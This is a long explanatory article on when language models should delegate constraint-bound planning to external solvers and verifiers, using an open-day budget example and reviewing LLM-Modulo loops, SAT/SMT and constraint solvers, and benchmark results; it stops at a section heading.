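# When language models should hand planning under hard constraints to external solvers and verifiers

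## Hard constraints, solvers and verifiers

Planning under hard constraints means choosing or sequencing actions so that the result stays within fixed limits. For example, a timetable cannot put one teacher in two rooms at the same hour, and a delivery round has to fit the van and the working day. People now bring such requests to large language models. A model can work out a plan by itself, write a plan for a separate program to check, or translate the request into a formal language and leave the planning to a program built for search. Researchers disagree about which of these a model should do, and much of the disagreement depends on fairly old computer science about why planning is difficult.

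A hard constraint is a condition that a plan must meet to be valid, such as a spending limit. If the budget for an event is 1,000 euros, a plan that costs 1,050 is invalid, however sensible the rest of it is. A soft constraint is a preference, such as for a sunny courtyard over a basement, that can make a plan better or worse but not invalid. A plan that meets every hard constraint is feasible, and a request that no plan can meet is infeasible.

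### An organiser with 1,000 euros

Suppose the organiser of an open day has 1,000 euros and 10 volunteer hours, and wants as many visitors as possible. The organiser can choose from five activities and run each at most once.

| Activity | Cost (euros) | Volunteer hours | Visitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 500 | 5 | 90 |
| B | 400 | 4 | 70 |
| C | 350 | 3 | 60 |
| D | 300 | 3 | 50 |
| E | 250 | 3 | 45 |

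The obvious approach is to choose the most popular activity first, then the next most popular one that fits. This selects A and B, for 900 euros, 9 hours and 160 visitors, and the remaining 100 euros are not enough for another activity. Choosing by visitors per euro gives only 135 visitors, because A and E tie for the best rate and nothing else fits once the organiser has both. Choosing by visitors per hour selects C and then A, for 150 visitors.

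The best choice is B, C and E, which brings 175 visitors and uses exactly 1,000 euros and 10 hours. All three rules of thumb miss it because they pick A. A looks good on every measure, but it is so expensive that no plan with A and two other activities fits within the budget. Even the cheapest such plan, A with D and E, costs 1,050 euros. If the organiser's director now demands 180 visitors, the request is infeasible.

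### Finding, checking and proving

Checking a choice takes little computation. For B, C and E, the costs are 400 + 350 + 250 and the hours are 4 + 3 + 3, so checking each limit takes two additions and one comparison. A longer plan takes proportionally more additions. A verifier is a program outside the model that tests a finished plan against the constraints but does not search for one. A spreadsheet formula would be enough here.

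Finding a choice that respects both limits can take much more work than checking one. Each activity is either in or out, so five activities give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 choices, of which 19 respect both limits. In general, n activities give 2ⁿ choices. Twenty activities give about a million and fifty give about 1.1 quadrillion, although checking any one choice still takes only a few dozen sums. A solver is a program that searches for values that meet stated constraints.

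A proof that no plan exists, or that no better one does, has to cover every possible choice, either by checking each one or by an argument that deals with many at once. When a verifier accepts B, C and E, this shows that the organiser can afford them, but not that they are the best choice, since it would also have accepted A and B. Similarly, rejecting one plan for 180 visitors does not rule out the other 31 choices.

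A short argument of that kind works for the organiser's problem. If the organiser could ignore the volunteer hours and run any fraction of an activity for that fraction of its cost and visitors, the best total would be at least as high as the real one, because loosening the rules cannot lower it. The money would go first to the activities with the most visitors per euro. Those are A and E, at 0.18 each, which together take 750 euros and bring 135 visitors. B has the next best rate, 0.175, so spending the last 250 euros on it brings another 43.75. No choice within the budget can therefore bring more than 178.75 visitors, which rules out 180. Since every visitor figure in the table is a multiple of 5, no real choice can bring more than 175. B, C and E bring 175, which proves that choice optimal without listing all 32.

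### Why some problems are hard, and why many instances are not

Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, the class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than n to the power k, where n is the size of the problem and k is a fixed number. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that fast, whether or not it can find them that fast. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid may take a long time but checking a full one takes seconds. The organiser's problem is also in NP once it includes a target: is there a choice within both limits that brings at least 175 visitors? Anyone who sees B, C and E can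 confirm that there is.

Some problems in NP are NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. For example, if we can quickly rewrite every timetable question as a packing question with the same answer, then a fast method for packing is also a fast method for timetables. In 1972, Richard Karp showed how to link problems from many fields in this way. He writes in *P Versus NP* that the technique has since covered thousands of problems, and that most combinatorial problems arising in practice are NP-complete. The organiser's problem is also NP-complete in its general form, with any number of activities and any costs, where it is a version of the knapsack problem.

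Nobody has found a fast method for solving an NP-complete problem, and most researchers think none exists. This question, called P versus NP, was still open in early December 2026, when Quanta Magazine reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved a simpler related conjecture, that the classes VP and VNP differ. Even a proof that P equals NP would not necessarily make solvers obsolete because, as Basu and Sabin note, the method it implied might be too slow to use.

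NP-completeness concerns the worst cases of a problem as its size grows, so it does not establish how hard any particular timetable or budget is. A large number of candidate solutions does not establish this either, because polynomial-time algorithms need not do "any searching at all", as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026).

The organiser's problem shows how this can happen. Suppose there are fifty activities instead of five, with costs in whole euros and times in whole hours. A program can keep a table with one entry for each combination of 0 to 1,000 euros and 0 to 10 hours, which makes 1,001 × 11 = 11,011 entries. Each entry holds the most visitors the organiser can get for that much money and time. The program takes the activities one by one and, for each entry, compares the best total without the new activity to the best total with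 it. After about 550,000 comparisons, it has found the exact optimum among 1.1 quadrillion choices. Every extra limit multiplies the size of the table, so with a dozen limits the table becomes unmanageable and the program needs a different method.

Practical solvers benefit from regularities that are harder to name. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre et al., 2023) reports the standard view that industrial problems contain a "hidden structure" which solvers exploit without anyone specifying it, and that the same solvers do badly on certain random and cryptographic problems. Researchers have only a partial theory of which problems solvers handle well. The size of a request is therefore a poor guide to how difficult it is or whether it needs a solver.

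### The tools

Every solver needs a formalization, which translates the request from ordinary language into variables and constraints that the solver can read. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form as a set of variables, the values each may take, and rules that are either true or false of those values. For a meeting, the variables might be the start and end hours, the possible values the hours from 9 to 17, and the rules everybody's busy times and the length of the meeting. Formalization is attractive because the description stays short even when the search is very large. With n variables and d possible values, the length of the description grows roughly like n + d, while the worst-case search grows like d to the power n. Twenty variables with ten values each can be described on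 a short page, but they have 100 billion billion possible combinations.

Satisfiability (SAT) solvers work with variables that are either true or false. Fichte and colleagues give a small example with three variables and four rules: at least one variable is true, at least one is false, the second is true if the first is, and the second or the third is true. Making the first two true and the third false satisfies all four. A solver searches by trying a value for one variable, working out which other values it forces, and backtracking when a rule fails. Since around 2000, the leading solvers have also added a new rule after each failure to avoid repeating the same conflict. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on joining solvers to language models, notes that they now routinely handle millions of variables. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, such as the well-known Z3,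 extend the method to arithmetic, so a rule can involve a sum of euros. Anyone can check a reported solution by putting its values into the rules. A report that no solution exists is harder to trust, and for years nobody had a good way to check one. Modern SAT solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check, though such proofs can be enormous. The proof for a puzzle about Pythagorean triples takes up 200 terabytes.

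A second family of tools is better suited to making the best use of limited resources. Integer programming solvers maximise or minimise a total subject to limits that are also sums, with some of the quantities restricted to whole numbers. They rely on bounds like the 178.75 above. If the bound for a whole group of choices is no better than a plan already found, the solver drops the group without examining it. Krupke's *The CP-SAT Primer* lists Gurobi and CPLEX, both commercial, among the most successful. These solvers often manage hundreds of thousands of variables but can struggle when a problem has many logical conditions ("if the hall is booked, then the choir sings outside"). Constraint programming solvers handle such conditions easily, and Google's *Constraint Optimization* gives staff rosters as a typical use, but the classical ones often struggle with more than a few thousand variables.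 CP-SAT, part of Google's free OR-Tools package, overcomes many of these weaknesses, according to *The CP-SAT Primer*. It ends each run with one of five results: optimal, feasible, infeasible, invalid model or unknown. For the organiser, it would report B, C and E as optimal and the demand for 180 visitors as infeasible. "Unknown" means that time ran out before the solver found a plan or proved that none exists, so a language model that reported this to a user as "impossible" would be wrong.

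Planners are solvers that output a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Order doesn't matter in the organiser's choice, but it does when one van moves the tables and loudspeakers between three halls, because each trip changes what the next one can carry. Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes a PDDL problem as two files. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the relations that can hold between them and the possible actions. An action such as "drive" has a condition (the truck is in one city, and a road joins it to another) and an effect (the truck is now in the other city). The task file lists the actual trucks, packages and cities, the starting state and the goal. Some planners stop at any valid plan, while others look for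 the shortest or cheapest, which is much harder. The best-known verifier for PDDL, VAL, steps through a finished plan and checks whether it is valid.

A sound tool never accepts or returns an answer that breaks a stated constraint, and a complete one will find an answer whenever one exists, given enough time. Both guarantees cover only the constraints in the formalization. If someone mistakenly enters the budget as 10,000 euros, a sound solver can return a plan that exceeds the real budget. A language model planning on its own offers neither guarantee, as Corrêa and colleagues point out, though its plans may very often be right.

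### How a language model answers, and how it calls a tool

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model keeps no memory between calls, so, as Szeider explains, the software resends the whole conversation at every turn for the model to continue.

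When a model writes that a plan costs 1,000 euros in total, it generates that figure token by token, like the rest of the sentence. The figure may well be correct. Current models often write out long working before they answer, and with five activities a model can list all 32 choices and add up the costs. But nothing in token-by-token generation itself compares the total with the budget. A model that makes this comparison correctly does so because training has made it likely to.

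A tool call is text that a language model writes to have a program run. The developer describes the available programs in the model's input. To call one, the model writes the program's name and input instead of continuing its answer. The surrounding software recognises the call, runs the program and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. It may then make another call, for instance to correct an error, or write its answer. The model determines whether and when to make a call, unless the developer has fixed the steps in advance.

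In one of Szeider's sessions, the user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna, and supplies a table of distances. The other eight cities can be visited in 40,320 orders. The model writes the problem in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints, and calls a solver, which finds a route of 1,564 kilometres and proves that no shorter one exists. The model then puts the route into a sentence for the user, so its own work is only translation. Delegation means passing the search for a plan, or the check on it, to an outside program in this way.

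### Four views on delegation

Some researchers would let the model draft plans but release only those that pass a sound external verifier, with any errors going back to the model for another try. Others would have the model only translate the request, leaving a solver to find a plan or prove that none exists. A more recent view, held largely because models have improved, is that the strongest now plan well enough to do the whole job unaided, at least where any feasible plan will do. Still others think the model should decide case by case, delegating only when it would probably go wrong alone.

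## The case for checking every plan outside the model

The best-known argument for outside checking comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model is a good source of candidate plans, but that nothing in how it works guarantees that those plans are correct. The paper therefore recommends that a sound verifier outside the model approve every plan before anyone uses it.

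### Why even a good planner needs a check

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that planning takes both knowledge and assembly. A planner has to know which actions exist, what each one requires and what it changes. It then has to combine the actions so that they do not interfere, for instance by spending the same money twice. Language models have learned a great deal about planning from their training text, so their plans usually look sensible. A model's wedding plan, for example, can look excellent but fail when someone follows it exactly. Kambhampati and colleagues think that many people who report planning ability in models mistake this knowledge for all that planning requires.

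They also argue that a model cannot be doing principled reasoning by itself, because it takes about the same time to produce each token whatever the question, whereas the work needed to solve a hard problem grows with the problem's size. This argument is weaker now that a model can write thousands of tokens of working on a hard request and very few on an easy one. But a narrower claim still holds: no amount of working guarantees that the final plan satisfies the constraints.

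The case for outside checking is strongest when it rests on that narrower claim, because it then holds even if models plan well. Suppose a model gets 99 budgets in 100 right. The organiser of the open day cannot tell from a confident answer whether this budget is the wrong one, but can find out at once with a spreadsheet.

### The planning failures of 2022 to 2024

The view grew out of experiments in which models planned very badly. Kambhampati (2024) recalls in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that his group began testing GPT-3 in the summer of 2022 on the kind of problems used in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. The best known was Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. These tests became the PlanBench benchmark, whose standard Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks each.

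Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems, and Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of early 2024, solved 356. The group also disguised the problems by renaming the objects and actions without changing the logic, so that a move might become "attack" or "feast". The new names make no difference to an ordinary planner, but GPT-4 solved only one of the 600 disguised problems and Claude 3 Opus solved none. Kambhampati took such results as evidence of "approximate retrieval", meaning that the models pieced together plans from similar text in their training data rather than working them out.

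The test shows that these models depended heavily on familiar words. It is weaker evidence that they could not plan at all, since people would also find it hard to stack blocks by "feasting" and "attacking". The finding also did not hold for a later model. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write out long working before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, and the group now called it an approximate reasoner. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%.

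Fast Downward, a standard planner, solved all 600 ordinary problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem. These models are all now about two years old or older, and Corrêa and colleagues have since found that frontier models rival dedicated planners.

### How the LLM-Modulo loop works

The group's design, LLM-Modulo, takes its name loosely from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). The model first proposes a plan, and a set of critics then tests it, each covering one aspect, such as the budget or the timetable. Critics for hard constraints have to be sound, so they are normally programs. VAL can check a plan written in PDDL, and a simulator can check a plan where nobody has written the rules down. The group lets a language model act as the critic for soft constraints, such as style or the user's tastes, because a mistake about a preference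 cannot make the plan invalid.

When a plan fails, the critic returns a message, which may be a bare "try again", one error or a full list of errors. Some critics also suggest a change to the plan. A controller combines the messages into a new prompt, and the model tries again. If recent attempts were too alike, the controller can steer the model towards a different kind of plan. The loop ends when a plan passes every hard critic. If none does within a fixed number of rounds, the loop stops and the user gets no plan.

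The model also rewrites its plan in the format each critic reads and helps users fill the gaps in a vague request. It helps experts describe the domain, list the critics they need and write the code for those critics. Kambhampati and colleagues complain that researchers who use models only as translators for solvers waste most of the models' abilities.

An expert approves the description of each domain once, and the user settles the details of each request once. People stay out of the loop itself, partly because reviewing every round would take too much of their time. The other reason is the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Similarly, someone who knows the right answer and keeps prompting until the model reaches it may be doing the planning without noticing.

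The model is not allowed to be a hard critic. In the group's early tests, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them.

### The organiser's request in the loop

Suppose the model proposes A, B and E, which would bring 205 visitors. The budget critic rejects the plan because it costs 1,150 euros, which is 150 over the limit. The hours critic rejects it because it takes 12 hours, which is 2 over. The controller puts both messages into a new prompt, and the model drops E. A and B cost 900 euros and take 9 hours, so both critics pass them, and the loop returns a plan for 160 visitors. The organiser can rely on this plan being affordable. But B, C and E would have brought 175 visitors, and neither critic checks whether another plan would bring more.

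One remedy is to add a critic that requires each new plan to bring more visitors than the last accepted one. The model might then propose B, D and E, for 165 visitors, and then B, C and E, for 175. The next plan would need more than 175, so every later proposal would fail until the loop stopped. The loop can therefore find the best plan without proving that it is the best.

The director's demand for 180 visitors raises the same difficulty. B, C and D would bring exactly 180, but they cost 1,050 euros, so the budget critic rejects them. Every other proposal will also be rejected by at least one critic. Ten rejections, like a solver's "unknown", don't show that no valid plan exists. With only five activities, the controller could prove it by requiring a new combination each time until all 32 had been checked. Fifty activities would give too many combinations for this, so the organiser would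 need a solver or a bound like the 178.75 worked out earlier.

A verifier also has nothing to test when a model declares a request impossible, and models sometimes call solvable problems impossible as well as writing plans for unsolvable ones. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems that they had made unsolvable. It recognised 27 of them, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54, all of which a verifier would have rejected. But in a version with random strings for names, o1-preview also called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, and no check on finished plans can catch that error.

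### The 2024 evaluation

The position paper offered only small case studies. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on four tasks from two public benchmarks. TravelPlanner asks for an itinerary of several days within a budget, using listed flights, restaurants and rooms, and the rooms have their own rules, such as a minimum stay. The other three tasks come from Natural Plan: ordering a trip through three to ten cities, meeting as many friends as possible around a town, and finding a meeting time that fits everyone's calendar. The prompts contained all the information needed, and the loop ran for at most ten rounds. The figures below are the percentages of requests solved, first by the model alone and then in the loop.

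| Task and number of requests | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TravelPlanner (180) | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trip planning (1,600) | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting planning (1,000) | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar scheduling (1,000) | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every model improved on every task, but the comparison favours the loop. The critics were the benchmarks' own marking code, and the loop had up to ten attempts where the model alone had one. Some of the gain must come from the extra attempts. The content of the feedback also mattered, at least on calendars, where GPT-4o mini did consistently worse when told only that the time was wrong than when told why. Asking for several candidates in each round helped much more, raising the result on that task from 61.6% to 87.4%.

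The change in how the system handles failures seems more important than the change in scores. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o alone produced 15 valid itineraries and failed on 165 requests, and nothing showed the user which itineraries were valid. In the loop, it produced 43 valid itineraries and returned nothing for the other 137 requests. The success rate is low, but a traveller can act on every itinerary the system returns.

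Meeting planning is the awkward case because the task is to meet as many friends as possible, but the only critic besides the format check tests whether each planned meeting can take place. It would pass a plan to meet one friend when five were available, just as the organiser's critics passed A and B.

The loop also solved few problems where the models rarely came close to an answer. On the 200 ten-city trips, it raised the number solved from 8 to 15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0 to 6 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mini solved none either way. A stronger model made better use of the same critics. When Valmeekam and colleagues put o1-preview in the loop, its score on the large Blocksworld problems rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds, and its TravelPlanner score rose from 10% to 65%. The TravelPlanner run cost $432, or about $2.40 per request, compared with $68 for o1-preview alone.

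### Later variants

Checking only finished plans can waste a lot of work on a plan that went wrong at the second step. *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier*, by Shao, You and colleagues, uses the verifier during the search. The model proposes several next steps for each partial plan, and the verifier removes any that break a rule. When a plan is complete, the verifier scores it against each goal, and the program passes those scores back to the steps that led to it. The program then rates each partial plan by its lowest goal score and keeps only the highest-rated ones.

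Their tests include a problem similar to the organiser's, in which the model must pick ten blocks from between 50 and 200, include certain colours and get the highest total score. DeepSeek-V3 found the best total in 72% of cases with this method, against 8% when it judged its own partial plans. But on arithmetic puzzles where four numbers must be combined to make 24, 28 or 30, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the verifier's scores than with its own judgement. A short program that sorts the blocks by score would solve the block problem every time, so 72% is an improvement over other ways of using a model but not a reason to prefer a model to a solver.

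*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system Kambhampati helped build, checks the model's working while the model is still writing it. At intervals the software starts a copy of the model and asks it to extract the current state, such as the moves made so far in a maze. Programs test that state while the original model keeps writing. If they find a violation, the software discards everything after that point and resumes with the error message added. After five failed corrections it answers "No solution", which again means only that it found none. For agents that act on real accounts, it holds back any action that changes data until the check finishes.

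An agent's plan can also depend on values that are unknown until it runs, such as the price a booking site will return. *Soteria* (2026) handles this by working out everything that could be true at each point in a plan and rejecting the plan if any possibility might break a rule.

*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a system that leaves planning for a modular factory to a formal SMT planner. Language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) interpret the request, explain the result and, when the planner proves that no plan exists, suggest a change to the factory's description for a person to approve. The system handled all four feasible requests correctly, and all five cases that needed repairs ended in a plan. The evaluation had 23 test cases and no outside users, so it shows that the arrangement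 can work but not how often it would fail in practice.

### Objections and replies

The argument's main weakness is that a sound critic, like any sound tool, guarantees only the constraints that somebody has encoded. A plan can meet all of those and still be wrong, as happened in the factory system. A user wanted a part moved and drilled, but the request was infeasible as stated. In two of five runs, the model proposed making the destination the same as the starting point. The planner then found a valid plan, but it left out the transport the user had asked for.

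A correct verifier can also receive the wrong input. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes one that passed all 42 of its own tests but failed in use because the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems. Bhat and colleagues likewise warn that their guarantee holds only if the model extracts the state correctly. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that an expert should approve the rules before the loop runs. This helps with the rules but does not protect against errors in translating each new plan for the critics.

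Someone also has to write the critics, and the group argues that models can do most of this work. When Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics for their tasks, the results matched the benchmarks' own code after small fixes to syntax and function calls. Bhat and colleagues have a model write a formal version of a policy, a verifier for each rule and a machine-checked proof that the verifier matches the rule, so that a person needs to review only the formal version. These methods suit an airline or a telephone company, which has a written policy and thousands of similar requests. They are less convincing for a one-off request with unusual conditions, where the user may be the only person who knows the rules and may never have written code. The organiser's two sums are among the easier checks to write.

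Completeness is harder to defend. The loop can return a plan only if the model eventually proposes one, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept this. In an early test with feedback from VAL, the loop reached 82% on ordinary Blocksworld within 15 rounds but only about 10% on the disguised version, where the model rarely produced anything close to a valid plan. Their remedies are more varied prompts and better models. The o1-preview results show that a better model can help a great deal, but neither remedy guarantees completeness. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) has the model write one program to solve every problem in a domain, along with a proof of completeness that the proof assistant Lean can check. This guarantees completeness in domains where the model can find both the program and the proof.

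Kambhampati and colleagues concede that when a solver exists for a problem, it can be orders of magnitude more efficient than the loop. They defend the loop for requests that no single solver can express. Their example is NASA mission planning, where nobody has a complete formal model of the mission, and various people and programs each confirm that they have no objection from their own point of view. Adding another critic to such a process is easier than fitting every concern into one solver's language. This argument is persuasive for problems of that kind, but not for a budget with a timetable, which a single solver can express.

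Better models have not changed the group's position much. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) point out that developers train reasoning models by generating many answers and rewarding those that a verifier accepts. They regard this as moving LLM-Modulo into training. The trained model's first guess is more often right, so the loop needs fewer rounds, but training does not test the particular plan in front of the user. Checking that plan against a spending limit or a timetable takes almost no effort, so there seems little reason to skip it even with an excellent model. But when writing the critics would take an expert several days and a bad plan would do little harm, requiring every plan to pass an outside verifier is excessive.

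## The case for translating the request and letting a solver search

In the LLM-Modulo loop, the language model still has to come up with the plan. Supporters of a second approach would leave that to a solver and use the model only to translate the request and explain the result. The goal is older than language models. Szeider recalls that the computer scientist Eugene Freuder summed up the promise of constraint programming in 1997 as "The user states the problem, the computer solves it." In practice, few users could state a problem in a form that a solver accepts, so experts had to do it for them, which a language model might now do instead.

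### Why translating may be easier than planning

The main argument is that a formalization stays short even when the search is enormous. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) work this out for planning problems in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*. With ten blocks, there are about 100 possible facts like "this block is on that one". Each can be true or false, so there are around 10³⁰ combinations, most of them physically impossible. A model that translates the problem only has to write down the facts that hold at the start and those wanted at the end, which takes a line or two per block. A model that does the planning itself has to find a path through the combinations. Thinking for longer lets it try more paths but doesn't reduce how many there are.

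Jiang and colleagues tested translation on Blocksworld problems with up to 100 blocks. When Gemini 3 Flash planned by itself, it solved 20% or fewer of the problems with 30 blocks. When it translated the problems instead, every translation was correct, even with 100 blocks. The researchers supplied the domain file, so the model only had to write the task file. The planner also ran out of time on the larger problems, so they counted a translation as a success if it matched a reference file. The result is good evidence that translation scales, but it doesn't show that a user would have received a plan. The search can still be hard for a solver. In one test, reported in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), the classical planner LAMA failed on even the smallest Blocksworld problems, while Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans for much larger ones.

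Some short requests also have very long translations. "There are 10,000 blocks, and the even-numbered ones are in one stack" becomes tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. On a task about serving sandwiches, Gemini 3 Flash translated 80% of the problems correctly when they had 300 children but could not finish when they had 1,000. Jiang and colleagues propose having the model write a short Python program that generates the PDDL instead.

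A second argument, made in *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is that a translation stays close to the user's words. "At most 10 volunteer hours" becomes a single inequality. The organiser doesn't say which activity to consider first, so a model that writes the plan itself has to work that out. The third argument is that a solver can prove that a plan is the best one or that no plan exists.

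### The organiser's request as a constraint model

A constraint model has variables and constraints, and may include an objective (*CP-SynC*, 2026). The organiser's model has five variables, a to e, one for each activity. Each variable is 1 if its activity runs and 0 if it does not.

- Objective: maximise 90a + 70b + 60c + 50d + 45e
- Budget: 500a + 400b + 350c + 300d + 250e ≤ 1,000
- Hours: 5a + 4b + 3c + 3d + 3e ≤ 10

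This is the complete formalization. A sixth activity would add one variable and three terms but double the number of choices from 32 to 64.

An integer programming solver might begin by splitting the choices into the 16 without A and the 16 with it. It first sets a to 0, which excludes A. To get a bound, it ignores the hours and allows fractions of activities, as in the calculation that gave 178.75. Of the remaining activities, E, B and C bring the most visitors per euro, and together they cost exactly 1,000 euros, so the bound involves no fractions. They take 10 hours, which is within the limit, so they also form a real plan. No other choice without A can bring more than their 175 visitors.

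The solver then sets a to 1. The bound for these 16 choices is 178.75, and every total is a multiple of 5, so none of them can beat 175. The solver drops them all, which means one split was enough to cover all 32 choices. A solver that did not use the fact that totals are multiples of 5 would need three more splits. For example, choosing both A and B leaves only 100 euros, which rules out C, D and E and gives a total of 160 visitors.

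The solver returns the status "optimal", the values 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the total of 175. The language model then tells the organiser to run B, C and E.

### When no plan exists

The director's demand for 180 visitors adds one more constraint:

- Target: 90a + 70b + 60c + 50d + 45e ≥ 180

The solver now correctly reports that the problem is infeasible, but the organiser also needs to know what to change. Solvers such as Z3 let the programmer label each constraint. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it returns the labels of constraints that together produce it. This list is called an unsatisfiable core.

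Here the core can be as small as the budget and the target, because the bound of 178.75 was calculated without the limit on hours. Finding more volunteers would therefore not help. The hours and the target do not conflict, since B, C and D would bring 180 visitors in exactly 10 hours. The model can then remove the budget limit and ask the solver for the cheapest plan with 180 visitors. That plan is B, C and D, which costs 1,050 euros, so the director would need another 50 euros.

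In real cases, a core may include constraints that the conflict doesn't depend on, so a solver might list the hours as well. A request can also contain several separate conflicts, and fixing one then reveals another.

### A travel planner built on Z3

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to TravelPlanner, the itinerary benchmark on which o1-preview reached 65% in the LLM-Modulo loop. The benchmark's database has 312 cities, 3.8 million flights and about 5,000 places to stay.

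The model first writes, in English, the steps for turning the request into constraints, under nine headings such as flights, restaurants and budget. It then converts each step into Python code that looks up prices and times and states the constraints for Z3. For example, a five-day trip to two cities involves three journeys. The model writes that the first is on day 0, the last is on day 4 and the other is on a day in between, and then codes this as a few short conditions. Z3 searches for values that satisfy all the constraints, and the model turns those values into an itinerary.

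The system produced a valid itinerary for 93.9% of the 1,000 test requests with Claude 3 Opus, 90.2% with GPT-4 and 67.8% with Mistral Large. On a separate set of 180 requests, GPT-4 solved 4.4% alone and 93.3% with the solver. o1-preview solved 10.0% of those 180 alone, but the researchers found it too slow to run inside their system, so they tested it only alone.

On the test set with Claude 3 Opus, the system delivered 954 itineraries, and 15 of them broke a rule. Because the solver is sound, those mistakes must have arisen in translating the request for the solver or the result for the user. The solver hit its 30-minute limit on 1.3% of requests across both sets. A typical request took about four minutes with GPT-4, including 167 seconds to write the code and 38 seconds to run the solver.

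The 10% figure is now out of date, since o1-preview came out in September 2024. On a different travel benchmark, *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 met every requirement on 46.2% of 533 solvable tasks and correctly refused 97.0% of the impossible ones. Its plans were physically possible 86.3% of the time. Its most common failure was missing something the traveller wanted, which the request may have only implied. A solver alone would not fix this, because it enforces only the constraints the model has written down.

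The 93.9% result also depended on a lot of human work. Hao and colleagues wrote out the steps for three example requests and the code for nearly every step. They supplied the functions that search the database, tuned the prompts on other requests from the training set, and adjusted the prompts for Mistral Large. The exact wording of the prompts mattered only moderately. GPT-4's score fell from 93.3% to 86.7% when GPT-4o paraphrased them all. As with hand-written critics, this effort makes more sense for a travel company than for someone planning one open day.

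To test how well the prompts generalized, the researchers added constraints that the examples did not cover, such as non-stop flights and particular airlines. The model could write steps for these once the prompt included a few lines describing them. They then tried four unrelated tasks, giving GPT-4o one travel example and a short description of each task. It found the best plan in 89 of 100 cases, including all 25 tours of ten cities but only 18 of 25 warehouse routes. In two cases that required picking ten different blocks with the highest total score, the model's code left out the rule that the blocks must differ, so the solver picked the same high-scoring blocks more than once.

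To test infeasible requests, Hao and colleagues wrote 39 impossible Christmas trips and altered 12 TravelPlanner requests so that no plan could meet them. When a request is infeasible, the solver returns a core, which is a set of constraints that can't all be met together. The constraints are labeled in English, so the model can read the core. In one case the core was "invalid flight for transportation 0". The model looked up the flights, found none between St. Petersburg and Rockford, and suggested another destination. Simulated users accepted or refused such suggestions, and some refused to change one particular thing, such as the budget or the airline. The solver tested each revised request.

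Within 20 rounds, the system found a feasible trip in 81.6% of cases on the first set and 91.7% on the second. Without a solver, the success rate was about 25% on both sets, but the model had only one round. A fairer test of the conflict reports is to remove them and change nothing else. With ten rounds, removing them lowered success from 78.6% to 63.7% on the Christmas trips and from 85% to 80% on the others. The reports help, though a model can often infer what is wrong without them.

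### Earlier systems

Hao and colleagues were extending a line of work that had moved more and more of the reasoning into outside programs, beginning with program-aided models. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had a model write its working as Python code and left the arithmetic to the computer, which raised Codex's score on school problems with large numbers from 23.1% to 61.2%. The model still had to work out the steps itself. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote only the PDDL task file and the planner Fast Downward did the search. The system produced optimal plans for 90% of Blocksworld problems, against 15% for GPT-4 alone. But an expert had to write the domain file, the system solved nothing without a worked example in the prompt, and the paper left open how a model would know when to call the planner. SatLM used Z3 for word problems and logic puzzles. On problems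 that needed several equations at once, Ye and colleagues report 69.4% for SatLM against 43.4% for programs that spelled out the steps. SatLM could also decline to answer when the constraints contradicted each other or allowed several answers. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used four kinds of solver for different types of problem and sent error messages back to the model so it could correct its translation.

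### Building the constraint model step by step

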